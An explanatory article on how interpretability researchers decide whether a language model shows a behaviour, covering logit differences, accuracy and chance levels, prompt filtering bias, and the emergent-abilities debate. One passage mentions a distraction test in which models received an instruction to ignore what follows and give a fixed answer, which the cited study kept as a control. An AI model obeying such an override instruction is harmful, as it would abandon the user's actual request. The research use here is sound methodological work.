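# Thresholds for declaring a model behaviour absent in interpretability experiments

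## How researchers measure whether a model shows a behaviour

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers who study language models, which predict how a text continues, usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts of the model that produce it. A behaviour is a regular preference in the model's output on a defined set of prompts, such as a tendency to finish a sentence with the right person's name. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the routine that several earlier studies shared. Researchers notice a behaviour, put together prompts that bring it out, and choose a metric for how well the model performs. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into layers or attention heads (the units that carry information from one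 position in the text to another), and cut connections one after another to see which of them the behaviour needs.

Researchers need to establish that a model has a behaviour before they look for the mechanism behind it, because otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. Each study therefore needs a rule for deciding when the behaviour is present. That rule also determines when the behaviour counts as absent, and a finding of absence can be wrong too.

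### From one prompt to a score

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made indirect object identification a standard test case. In this task, a model completes a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", because John is the giver and the sentence still lacks a receiver. The obvious wrong answer is "John". A simple rule for solving the task is to collect the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

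A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Wang and colleagues used only names that form a single token, so that one prediction settles the answer. At the end of the prompt the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. Writing z for a logit and p for a probability:

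p(Mary) = e^z(Mary) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, in this case z(Mary) − z(John). It has a direct reading in terms of odds. The probabilities of "Mary" and "John" have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

p(Mary) / p(John) = e^(z(Mary) − z(John))

The logit difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers. At 0, the model gives the two names equal probability. At 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for Mary, at 3 about 20 to 1 for Mary, and at −3 about 20 to 1 for John. Logits of 17 and 14 give the same odds as logits of 5 and 2.

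The logit difference between two tokens does not depend on how much probability the model gives to other tokens. A model that gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 3% has a logit difference of about 3, and so does a model that gives them 0.2% and 0.01% and puts most of its probability on a different word. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as an advantage. Some parts of the network only make it more likely that a name comes next. These parts raise both logits together, so the difference excludes their effect and isolates the choice between Mary and John. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the difference can grow either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell, and they advise checking the individual logits.

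The choice of wrong answer also matters. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that comparing the right name with a random one changes the task. A model that copied any name from the prompt would often pass that comparison, since the random name usually doesn't appear there. Copying would not help it choose the right name over "John", because both are in the prompt.

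Some tasks have many right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 is valid. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, score such a task by probability difference, which is the total probability of the valid endings minus the total probability of the invalid ones. It ranges from −1 to 1 and, unlike a logit difference, depends on how much probability the model gives to endings that are not numbers.

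### Accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of prompts the model gets right, and researchers define a right answer in two ways. For forced-choice accuracy, the correct token must score highest among a fixed set of candidates. For greedy accuracy, it must score highest among all tokens. If the most probable next word after the drink sentence is "the", with "Mary" second and "John" far behind, the prompt counts as a success under forced choice and a failure under greedy scoring. The reverse cannot happen, because a token that beats the whole vocabulary also beats the other candidates. As Mueller and colleagues note, forced-choice accuracy (which they call ranked-choice) is therefore an upper bound on greedy accuracy, and the gap can be wide enough to change whether researchers conclude that the model shows the behaviour.

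With two candidates, forced choice selects the name with the higher logit, so it is correct exactly when the logit difference, z(Mary) − z(John), is above zero. Two-way accuracy is therefore the share of prompts with a positive logit difference. A researcher can compute both accuracy and the average logit difference from the same list of differences, but the two can support different conclusions because accuracy keeps only the sign of each difference.

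An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from a model that doesn't use the information the task requires. For the drink sentence, that information is which name occurs twice. The chance level is normally 50% with two candidate answers and 25% with four, but only if the prompts offer no shortcut. If the right name always came first, a model that always chose the first name would score 100%. To prevent this, the usual prompts come in two patterns, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of misleading interpretability results, labels ABB and BAB. The right name comes first in ABB and second in BAB, so when the two patterns are equally common, a model that always chooses the first name scores 50%.

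The number of possible answers does not determine a chance level for greedy accuracy, because models that ignore the relevant information can score very differently. A model that picked at random from GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would almost never be right, while one that always ranked one of the two names first, but chose between them at random, would be right half the time.

### Counterfactual prompts

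Even a large logit difference on one prompt may have a cause unrelated to the behaviour, such as "Mary" being more common in the model's training text. To rule this out, researchers use counterfactual prompts, minimally altered versions of the original prompt for which the right answer changes or disappears.

| Change | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
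| The other name recurs | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John |
| A third person gives | When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | none |

Suppose z(Mary) − z(John) is +4 on the original prompt and −2 when Mary is the giver. Half the gap between these values (3) reflects the change of giver, and half their sum (1) is a constant bias towards "Mary" unrelated to the task. If the value were +4 on both prompts, the model would be right on the original every time but show no sign of the behaviour. On the third prompt, Mary and John are equally good receivers, so a value far from zero also suggests a bias unrelated to the behaviour under study.

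Mueller and colleagues say a model should also do well on counterfactual prompts before anyone analyses it. Their set for this task contains eight alterations. They use "counterfactual" broadly, to include changes that leave the correct answer the same.

### A behaviour that is clearly there

The classic example of a behaviour that is present is GPT-2 small, a model of roughly 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, choosing the right name to complete sentences like the one about the drink. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 prompts, generated by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, where chance is 50%. The mean probability of the right name was 49%, so even in this clear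 case about half of the probability was on other tokens.

These numbers are old. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-2 small, on their version of the task, and all four had a forced-choice accuracy of 1.00. GPT-2 small's greedy score was lower, at 0.92 in the same test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports a greedy score of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on 300 prompts. These greedy scores don't contradict the 99.3%, which is a two-way score.

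Wang and colleagues also looked for prompts that would weaken the behaviour. They had evidence that the model identifies the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice, so between the trip to the store and the gift they added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, or odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts. To check whether any extra sentence would cause this drop, they put John in the added sentence instead. The mean difference was then 3.64, and the model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts. A human reader would find both sets of prompts equally easy. A finding that a behaviour is present or absent therefore applies only to the prompts tested, and is hard to interpret if the study doesn't report them.

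### When a study declares absence

Researchers often judge a behaviour absent, without using that word, when they choose a model to study. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) tested 18 language models on 15 tasks in which the model must find a requested item, such as the city in a short story. They then analysed only the combinations of model and task with an accuracy above 70%. For the purposes of the study, this treats the behaviour as not shown in the other combinations, regardless of what the model might have done on other prompts.

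Comparing models of different sizes, or checkpoints (copies of one model saved during training), also involves judging whether a behaviour is absent, because a claim that an ability emerges at some point implies that it was missing before. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models, which have 154 checkpoints each, and measured indirect object identification on 70 prompts. They found that the attention heads that copy the right name to the output appear after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the rise in performance. They remark that analysing the internals of the earliest checkpoints, where performance is poor, is generally not meaningful.

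Control conditions also require something to be absent, such as the task or an effect on the model. The automated method of Conmy and colleagues takes one set of prompts with the behaviour and another where the task is not present, and uses the second set to overwrite parts of the model's computation on the first. Variengien and Winsor tried to distract models from a question with misleading text. One distractor, an instruction to ignore what follows and give a fixed answer, had no effect on the small or the large model, so they kept it as a control.

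Finally, a study may report as its result that a model cannot do something. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a greedy accuracy of 0.00 on addition and 0.06 on multiple-choice questions whose answers were in the prompt. Such low scores may not mean that the model lacks these abilities.

The effect of wrongly declaring a behaviour absent depends on how researchers use the result. If they exclude a model from a study on that basis, they bias the sample towards models that do well. If they make the mistake at a training checkpoint, they date the emergence of an ability too late. When a control contains the behaviour unnoticed, comparing against it subtracts part of what the researchers want to find. When the absence is a paper's main result, that result is wrong.

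### Terms for the internals and for the statistics

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a behaviour. Its faithfulness is how much of the full model's measured behaviour it reproduces when the rest of the model is disabled. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They disabled each head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit's mean logit difference was then within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%.

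A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information, such as which name occurs twice, from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Tigges and colleagues caution that the model may not use it.

A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with an observed score at a stated error rate. For example, ten right answers out of twenty on a two-way task is exactly the score expected from chance, but at the usual 5% error rate it is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to about 70%. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. When power is low, researchers will often report a false absence, meaning they call a behaviour absent when the model has it. It therefore helps to have four verdicts instead of two: present, weak,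 absent, and undetermined, which is for data that cannot distinguish absent from weak or present.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about whether a study should set a cut-off below which it treats a behaviour as not shown, and about where that cut-off should lie. Studies commonly set an accuracy threshold and examine a behaviour only in models that pass it. Others argue that behaviours are present by degrees, so the logit difference measures how strong a behaviour is and any single cut-off is arbitrary. A stricter position, from statistics, holds that anyone who declares a behaviour absent must state in advance the size below which an effect is too small to matter, and then show that the true effect is smaller than that. The most cautious view is that a failed test shows only that the model failed on those prompts under that scoring rule, and that the model may still have the ability.

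## The view that a behaviour must pass an accuracy mark before it is studied

The case for an accuracy threshold is that researchers need a behaviour to explain before they can look for the circuit behind it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), which compares the circuits behind different language tasks, argues that if a model cannot solve a task, "there may not be any task behavior to localize". Mueller and colleagues built the same condition into their benchmark, writing that for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful, the model "generally should be able to perform the task well". They attach no number to "well", and "generally" allows exceptions.

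### What goes wrong when a model guesses

Suppose a researcher ignores this advice and looks for a circuit in a model that picks between two names at random. The arithmetic of faithfulness breaks down first. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness as a ratio. Here m stands for the mean logit difference, and "empty" for the model with all its components disabled:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

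If the mean is 3.5 for the full model, 0 for the empty one and 3.1 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.89. If the model is guessing, the full model's mean might be 0.1. A circuit with a mean of 0.3 then has a faithfulness of 3, and one with a mean of −0.1 has a faithfulness of −1, although the choice of prompts alone can produce differences this small.

The search for important components is also unreliable. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and a researcher might disable each in turn and study the one with the largest effect. If no head had any effect and the 144 estimates differed only through independent sampling error, the largest would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. An estimate 2 standard errors above zero would count as statistically significant for a single head chosen in advance.

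*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives examples of this kind of error. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers ran a standard brain-imaging analysis on a dead salmon and found signs of social emotion, because they deliberately left out a correction for the number of locations they tested. The paper's own example is BERT, Google's language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the random network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe on its layers predicted this better than chance. The paper also lists earlier reports of plausible-looking circuits in random networks.

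An accuracy mark would have excluded all these networks, since a network with random weights has learned no task. The paper instead recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the finding is stronger in the real one. Twenty randomised versions are enough for a test at the 5% level. This control also catches an error that an accuracy mark misses, because a trained model can score 99% on a task while a probe on its activations does no better than a probe on a random network.

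The argument about noise applies to models that guess, but some models fail consistently. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, set no accuracy mark and show both kinds of failure. They gave GPT-2 small 12,000 pairs of sentences, one affirmative and one negated, built from eight templates. Their score is the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative beginning minus its log-probability after the negated one, and they count every positive score as a failure. The model failed on 51% to 100% of examples in seven of the eight templates. They then looked for the responsible attention heads in sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", where the failure rate was 60%, and reported a compact circuit for negation in layers 4 to 6.

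The evidence for that circuit is mixed. Disabling the heads raised the score on the study's own test sentences but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on an outside set of 360 sentence pairs. The study attributes the reversal to differences between template sentences and natural text. A supporter of accuracy marks would reply that unstable results are to be expected when the behaviour was never established.

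The score is also open to question. If "France" is less likely after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", the model has arguably registered the negation, yet the score is positive and counts as a failure. The model "failed" in this way on every sentence about capitals, and a researcher could reasonably ask what produces such a consistent response. An accuracy mark excludes this case along with the template about owning objects, where the argument about noise is more convincing because the failure rate was 51%, close to chance.

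### The marks that studies set

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked whether different models compare numbers in the same way. They used prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and scored the answers by forced choice between "Yes" and "No". They tested models on 1,000 random prompts with four-digit numbers and analysed the models that scored at least 98%. They give no reason for the 98% mark where they introduce it.

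Six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters passed. Five of them scored 99.7% or 99.8%. The sixth, Llama3-8b-instruct, scored 98.1%, one prompt above the mark and well within sampling error of it. The exact mark mattered because Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the four Qwen models among the six, all from Alibaba, share a circuit structure that models from other families lack. With a mark of 99%, Google's Gemma2-9b-instruct would have been the only model left from another family.

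In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a model that did poorly on the task they were studying. They tested whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. The model reads five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They generated 1,500 such sequences for each band of word frequency and tested five Pythia models. The four larger models had a greedy accuracy of at least 92.9%, which the researchers took as confirmation that the task was well within those models' capacity. The smallest, Pythia-70m, scored between 30% and 67%. They treated it as a "boundary case" and qualified their conclusions where its results differed from the others. For instance, they report that a core of connections common to most frequency bands recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance,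 but only in the models above 70 million parameters.

A strict accuracy mark would have excluded the behaviour in Pythia-70m from study. Picking at random among the 16 different tokens in the sequence would be right about 6% of the time, so even 30% accuracy is far better than such guessing. In the terms used here, the behaviour is weak in this model but not absent.

An accuracy threshold can also describe results after an experiment. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit for one form of syllogism ("all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C") and tests it on all 15 forms that are valid without further assumptions. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model's accuracy was at least 60%. The researchers could report this pattern only because they also tested forms with lower accuracy, which an entry requirement would have excluded.

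Mueller and colleagues state no numerical mark, but their choice of experiments suggests one between 73% and 79%. On the easier set of grade-school science questions, they evaluated circuits in Gemma-2 2B, which had an accuracy of 79%, but not in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, which had 73%. They probably didn't leave out Qwen to save computation, since it is the smaller model. Variengien and Winsor's 2023 mark is slightly lower, at 70%.

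These numbers look like conventions, but a simple calculation could justify a mark. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses. With two candidate answers, a guess is wrong as often as it is right, so there should be about one lucky right answer for every wrong one. At 70% accuracy, the model answers 30 prompts in 100 wrongly, so about 30 of its 70 right answers (43%) are lucky. At 98%, about 2 of its 98 right answers are lucky. With four candidates, a guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so at 70% accuracy about 10 of the 70 right answers (14%) are lucky. A researcher who wants nearly all the right answers to reflect the behaviour therefore needs a higher mark when there are fewer candidates.

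### Choosing what to study and declaring absence

Researchers can use an accuracy mark to decide which models are worth analysing or to report that models below the mark lack the behaviour, but these two uses need very different evidence.

Using an accuracy mark to choose which models to study implies nothing about the models that fall below it. Circuit analysis takes a lot of computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues put the time needed to extract their circuits at about 736 GPU hours. It is reasonable to use that time on models where the behaviour is strong and the measurements are stable. The mark can even be arbitrary, as long as the researchers state it and limit their conclusions to models that pass. A circuit shared by several models above 98% accuracy may not exist in a model at 85%, which might solve the task in another way.

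Scoring below an accuracy mark does not show that a model lacks the behaviour. Bhardia and colleagues would have left out a model that scored 90% on the 1,000 number comparisons. But 90% is about 25 standard errors above the chance level of 50%, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot compare numbers. A claim of absence depends on how close the score is to chance. If the mark is far above chance, models with a wide range of scores can have the behaviour and still fail the test.

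Researchers can easily go from using an accuracy mark to select models to using it as evidence that a behaviour is absent, without noticing the change. A study may plot the models that passed against model size and conclude that the behaviour appears at three billion parameters. This treats the models that failed as lacking the behaviour, although the researchers never tested them for its absence. If accuracy rose steadily with model size from 60% to 97%, the apparent size threshold would come entirely from the mark.

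### Keeping only the prompts the model gets right

Some researchers apply the same reasoning to individual prompts, arguing that one should look for the circuit that explains a behaviour on prompts where the behaviour occurs. Mueller and colleagues do this in the causal-variable part of their benchmark. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity that the model might compute on the way to its answer, such as the carried one in addition. To test whether certain activations hold the carried one, they run the model on 17 + 25 but replace those activations with the ones from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

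This test is hard to interpret if the model gets 17 + 25 wrong. The experiment therefore keeps only the examples where the model answers both the original prompt and all of its counterfactual prompts correctly. Gemma-2 2B answered 65% of the additions correctly, so if its errors on the two sums in a pair were independent, only about 42% of the pairs would remain.

Prompts that pass an accuracy filter may still show different behaviours. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They sorted prompts by how the model probably reached its prediction and compared the model's internals across the groups. Middle layers were important for exact recall, while later layers at the last token were critical for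 guesses and rules of thumb. A filter that keeps every correct answer mixes these cases, so an average over them may not describe any of them well.

Filtering also creates a statistical problem, which is most serious when the behaviour is absent. Let d be the logit difference on a prompt, and suppose that d varies from prompt to prompt with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation s. The model has no preference for the right answer, and its two-way accuracy is 50%. A researcher who keeps only the correct prompts keeps those with d above zero, which is the upper half of the distribution. The mean of that half is

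mean of d, given d > 0 = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

If s is 2, the kept prompts have a mean logit difference of 1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 for the right answer. Their accuracy is 100% by construction. An ordinary significance test won't reveal the problem, because the kept values are all positive and vary less than the full set, with a standard deviation of about 0.6s. With 50 kept prompts, the mean is more than 9 standard errors above zero, whatever the value of s.

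The same calculation works for any true mean. If the true mean is μ, the share of prompts that pass is Φ(μ/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean of the kept prompts is μ + s × φ(μ/s)/Φ(μ/s), where φ is the normal density. For s = 2 this gives:

| True mean logit difference | Share of prompts kept | Mean among kept prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 69% | 2.0 |
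| 2 | 84% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.1 |

The filter removes few prompts and barely changes the mean when the behaviour is strong, but it has a large effect when the behaviour is weak or absent, making even a model that leans towards the wrong answer appear to favour the right one. A reader who saw only the last column would struggle to tell the first three rows apart.

The filter can also hide evidence in the faithfulness ratio that the model is guessing. In an unfiltered set of guesses, the full model's mean logit difference is close to the empty model's, so the ratio's denominator is near zero and its values are visibly erratic. After filtering, the full model's mean is 0.8s while the empty model's may still be close to zero, so the ratio looks stable. Disabling the components that produced the lucky variation will then bring the logit difference back down. The researcher will have found real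 causes of the model's output on these prompts, but they explain only why these guesses happened to be correct.

Mueller and colleagues also require the model to answer the counterfactual prompt correctly, which solves part of the problem. A model that simply favours "Mary" cannot be right on both prompts, so the filter removes every pair and exposes the bias. But if the logit differences on the two prompts are independent, a quarter of the pairs pass by chance, and the mean logit difference on each kept prompt is still 0.8s.

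The bias also depends on what the researchers measure after filtering. In the addition test, they filter on one answer (42) and then test for another (32), so a lucky answer to the original sum does not by itself produce a positive result. Even with the filter, Gemma-2's results for the carried 1 were at chance. The risk of bias is greatest when a study filters on the sign of the logit difference and then reports that same difference as evidence of the behaviour.

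### Pass rates and fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to report the pass rate before filtering, along with the number of prompts and the chance level. If 104 of 200 prompts pass on a two-way task, the pass rate is 52%, which is about what guessing would produce. In the table above, the share of prompts kept differs clearly between rows even where the filtered means are close. Researchers who require correct answers on several prompts should give the pass rate for each condition, since the chance level falls with every prompt that must be correct.

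A further check is to measure the behaviour again on fresh prompts, without a filter. If the behaviour is absent, the mean logit difference on 200 new prompts will be close to 0 instead of the 1.6 found on the filtered set, with a standard error of about 0.14 when s is 2. Running the kept prompts again would not help, because a language model computes the same logits for the same text.

The new prompts also need new content. If the name "Mary" happened to raise accuracy in the first set, it will also raise accuracy in the second if it appears in the same role. Mueller and colleagues' private test set for indirect object identification therefore uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data. For each of three repetitions, Bayat Makou and colleagues sampled new tokens, generated new sequences and extracted a new circuit.

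A template can easily generate fresh prompts, but some tasks have a limited supply. The benchmark's multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has only 260 questions. For these tasks, researchers can split the data in two before filtering it, look for the circuit using the prompts the model answers correctly in the first part, and test it on all the prompts in the second. The second part should keep the prompts the model gets wrong, because a circuit can agree with a model on nearly all its correct answers and still miss most of its errors, as Zhang (2026) found for GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*.

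## The view that a behaviour is present by degrees

A threshold sorts models into those that show a behaviour and those that don't. Some researchers think the threshold creates most of this division. In their view, a model's preference for the right answer grows gradually as the model gets larger or trains for longer, so researchers should measure how strong the preference is. The mean logit difference reflects this strength, but accuracy doesn't.

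Even some researchers who use a threshold accept part of this view. Variengien and Winsor analysed only combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70%, but they point out that accuracy doesn't measure how much more probable the top token is than the alternatives. They added two continuous measures, the probability of the right token and the logit difference, but still chose their models by accuracy.

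### How accuracy depends on the mean

Suppose again that the logit differences have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. As in the calculation for filtered prompts,

two-way accuracy = Φ(μ/s)

Accuracy therefore depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread. A model with a mean of 0.5 and an s of 2 has an accuracy of Φ(0.25), or 60%. A second model with the same mean but an s of 0.25 has an accuracy of Φ(2), or 98%. The first model's logit differences are often large in both directions, so it is right only slightly more often than wrong. The second model's are small but favour the right answer on almost every prompt. A 70% threshold would exclude the first model and admit the second, although their mean logit differences are the same.

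The formula also gives the spread when the mean and accuracy are known. For GPT-2 small on the sentences about the drink, the mean of 3.56 and accuracy of 99.3% imply a spread of about 1.4. When an extra sentence repeats the right name, the mean of 1.23 and accuracy of 76.6% imply a spread of about 1.7. If the spread had not changed, accuracy would still have fallen to 80%, so the weaker average preference explains most of the drop.

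The model size at which a behaviour seems to appear also moves with the mark. Take five models of increasing size with a spread of 1 and means that rise in equal steps:

| Model | Mean logit difference | Two-way accuracy | Passes 70% | Passes 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 69% | no | no |
| B | 1.0 | 84% | yes | no |
| C | 1.5 | 93% | yes | no |
| D | 2.0 | 97.7% | yes | no |
| E | 2.5 | 99.4% | yes | yes |

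A study with a 98% accuracy threshold would find that the behaviour first appears in model E, and one with a 70% threshold would find that it first appears in model B, though no distinct change occurs at either point. Accuracy also understates improvement near the top of its range. The same half-logit step adds 15 percentage points between A and B but less than 2 between D and E.

If the prompts are very similar, accuracy can jump even without a pass mark. With a spread of 0.25, accuracy rises from 2% to 98% as the mean goes from −0.5 to 0.5. A researcher who fills a single template with different names may get a spread this small, and would then see accuracy change abruptly even though the model's preferences had shifted only slightly.

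### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known version of this argument concerns emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so calling an ability emergent includes claiming that it is absent from the smaller models. The paper also held that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability.

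Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these sudden appearances come from the way researchers score the answers. They started from the observation that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they assumed a power law, where N is the number of parameters, c is positive and α is negative:

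loss per token = (N/c)^α

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so this probability, p = exp(−(N/c)^α), rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and that the researcher counts it as right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^k

For a five-token answer, accuracy is 3% when p is 0.5, 17% when p is 0.7 and 59% when p is 0.9. Equal increases in p therefore raise accuracy slowly at first and then steeply. The same increases reduce the expected number of wrong tokens, k(1 − p), in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, so the accuracy formula is only approximate.

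"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. The paper used OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer.

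Small test sets can also make a rare behaviour look absent. A model that gets a five-token answer right about 3% of the time has about a 53% chance of getting none right in 20 attempts. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions, all the GPT-3 models scored above chance on both tasks, including models that had seemed unable to do arithmetic.

They also looked at published claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives one point if the right option has the highest probability. This figure would be more persuasive with a base rate, since most claims would appear under the most widely used metrics whatever the cause. Their test on Google's LaMDA models is stronger evidence because it keeps the task and the model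 fixed. The jumps under the multiple-choice score disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

In their last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues created an emergent ability on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cut-off. For some cut-offs, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

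Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis. They said explicitly that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that remained after a change of metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted performance on 12 tasks against training loss instead of model size. Performance on eight tasks improved from the start. The other four tasks were exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability of the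 right option instead of accuracy on the exam questions.

The Brier score, however, also improved before the turning point. Du and colleagues respond that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. For example, on a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option chosen at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, but it is no better at identifying the right answer, since both models give the right option an average probability of 25%. A continuous measure can therefore improve while the behaviour stays absent, so anyone who prefers degrees to cut-offs has to check that the chosen measure tracks the behaviour.

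Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) later concluded in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. One of their examples is a score that measures how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. The score has no cut-off, yet it changes abruptly in a narrow window of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models studied. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that several continuous measures jumped together during training, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation.

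A smooth average doesn't prove that a behaviour develops gradually. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples by how the model's loss on them changes over time. Some groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, although the overall loss curve showed nothing unusual at those points. If a model learns many small things suddenly but at different times, its average performance on them will rise smoothly.

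*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test to separate the two explanations. Researchers score models of different sizes by both the original metric and a continuous one, use the continuous curve to predict the size at which the original score should jump, and compare the prediction with the actual jump. A break in the continuous score would count against the metric explanation. A theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds that researchers should look at easy and hard prompts separately, because mixing them can create an apparent threshold.

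A score of zero on five-digit sums is weak evidence that a model cannot add, because strict scoring would produce a score near zero even for a model that gets half the digits right. The flat stretch that Du and colleagues found is much better evidence of absence, because the probability of the right option there was no higher than chance. The view that behaviours come by degrees doesn't imply that every model has a little of every behaviour.

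### Reading accuracy and the mean together

A single prompt can dominate the mean logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is −0.2 on nine prompts and +6 on a tenth. The mean is 0.42, which suggests a mild preference for the right answer, but accuracy is 10%. The standard deviation is about 1.9, so if the logit differences were normally distributed, accuracy would be 59%. A gap that large between the predicted and observed accuracy is a sign that a few prompts account for the mean.

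Low accuracy also doesn't show that the behaviour is absent in this example. On a two-way task, 10% is as far from chance as 90%. If the prompts are independent, a model that guessed would get at most one of ten right only about 1% of the time. The nine values of −0.2 look like a slight but regular preference for the wrong answer, which is itself a behaviour. The same issue arose in the negation study, where GPT-2 small "failed" on every sentence about capitals.

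Researchers can avoid both mistakes by reading the two measures together. In this table, "near chance" excludes scores far below chance, and "near zero" excludes strongly negative means.

| | Mean clearly above zero | Mean near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy well above chance** | Present | Weak |
| **Accuracy near chance** | Weak if many prompts contribute to the mean, otherwise undetermined | Candidate for absent |

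GPT-2 small on the drink sentences belongs in the top left cell. The model with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.25 belongs in the top right, because its preference is reliable but small. A model can also have high accuracy and a mean near zero if it is right by a small margin on most prompts and wrong by a large margin on a few. For example, nine values of +0.2 and one of −6 give an accuracy of 90% and a mean of −0.42. In that case, the researcher should look at the exceptions before deciding, since they may share a name or sentence pattern that causes the errors.

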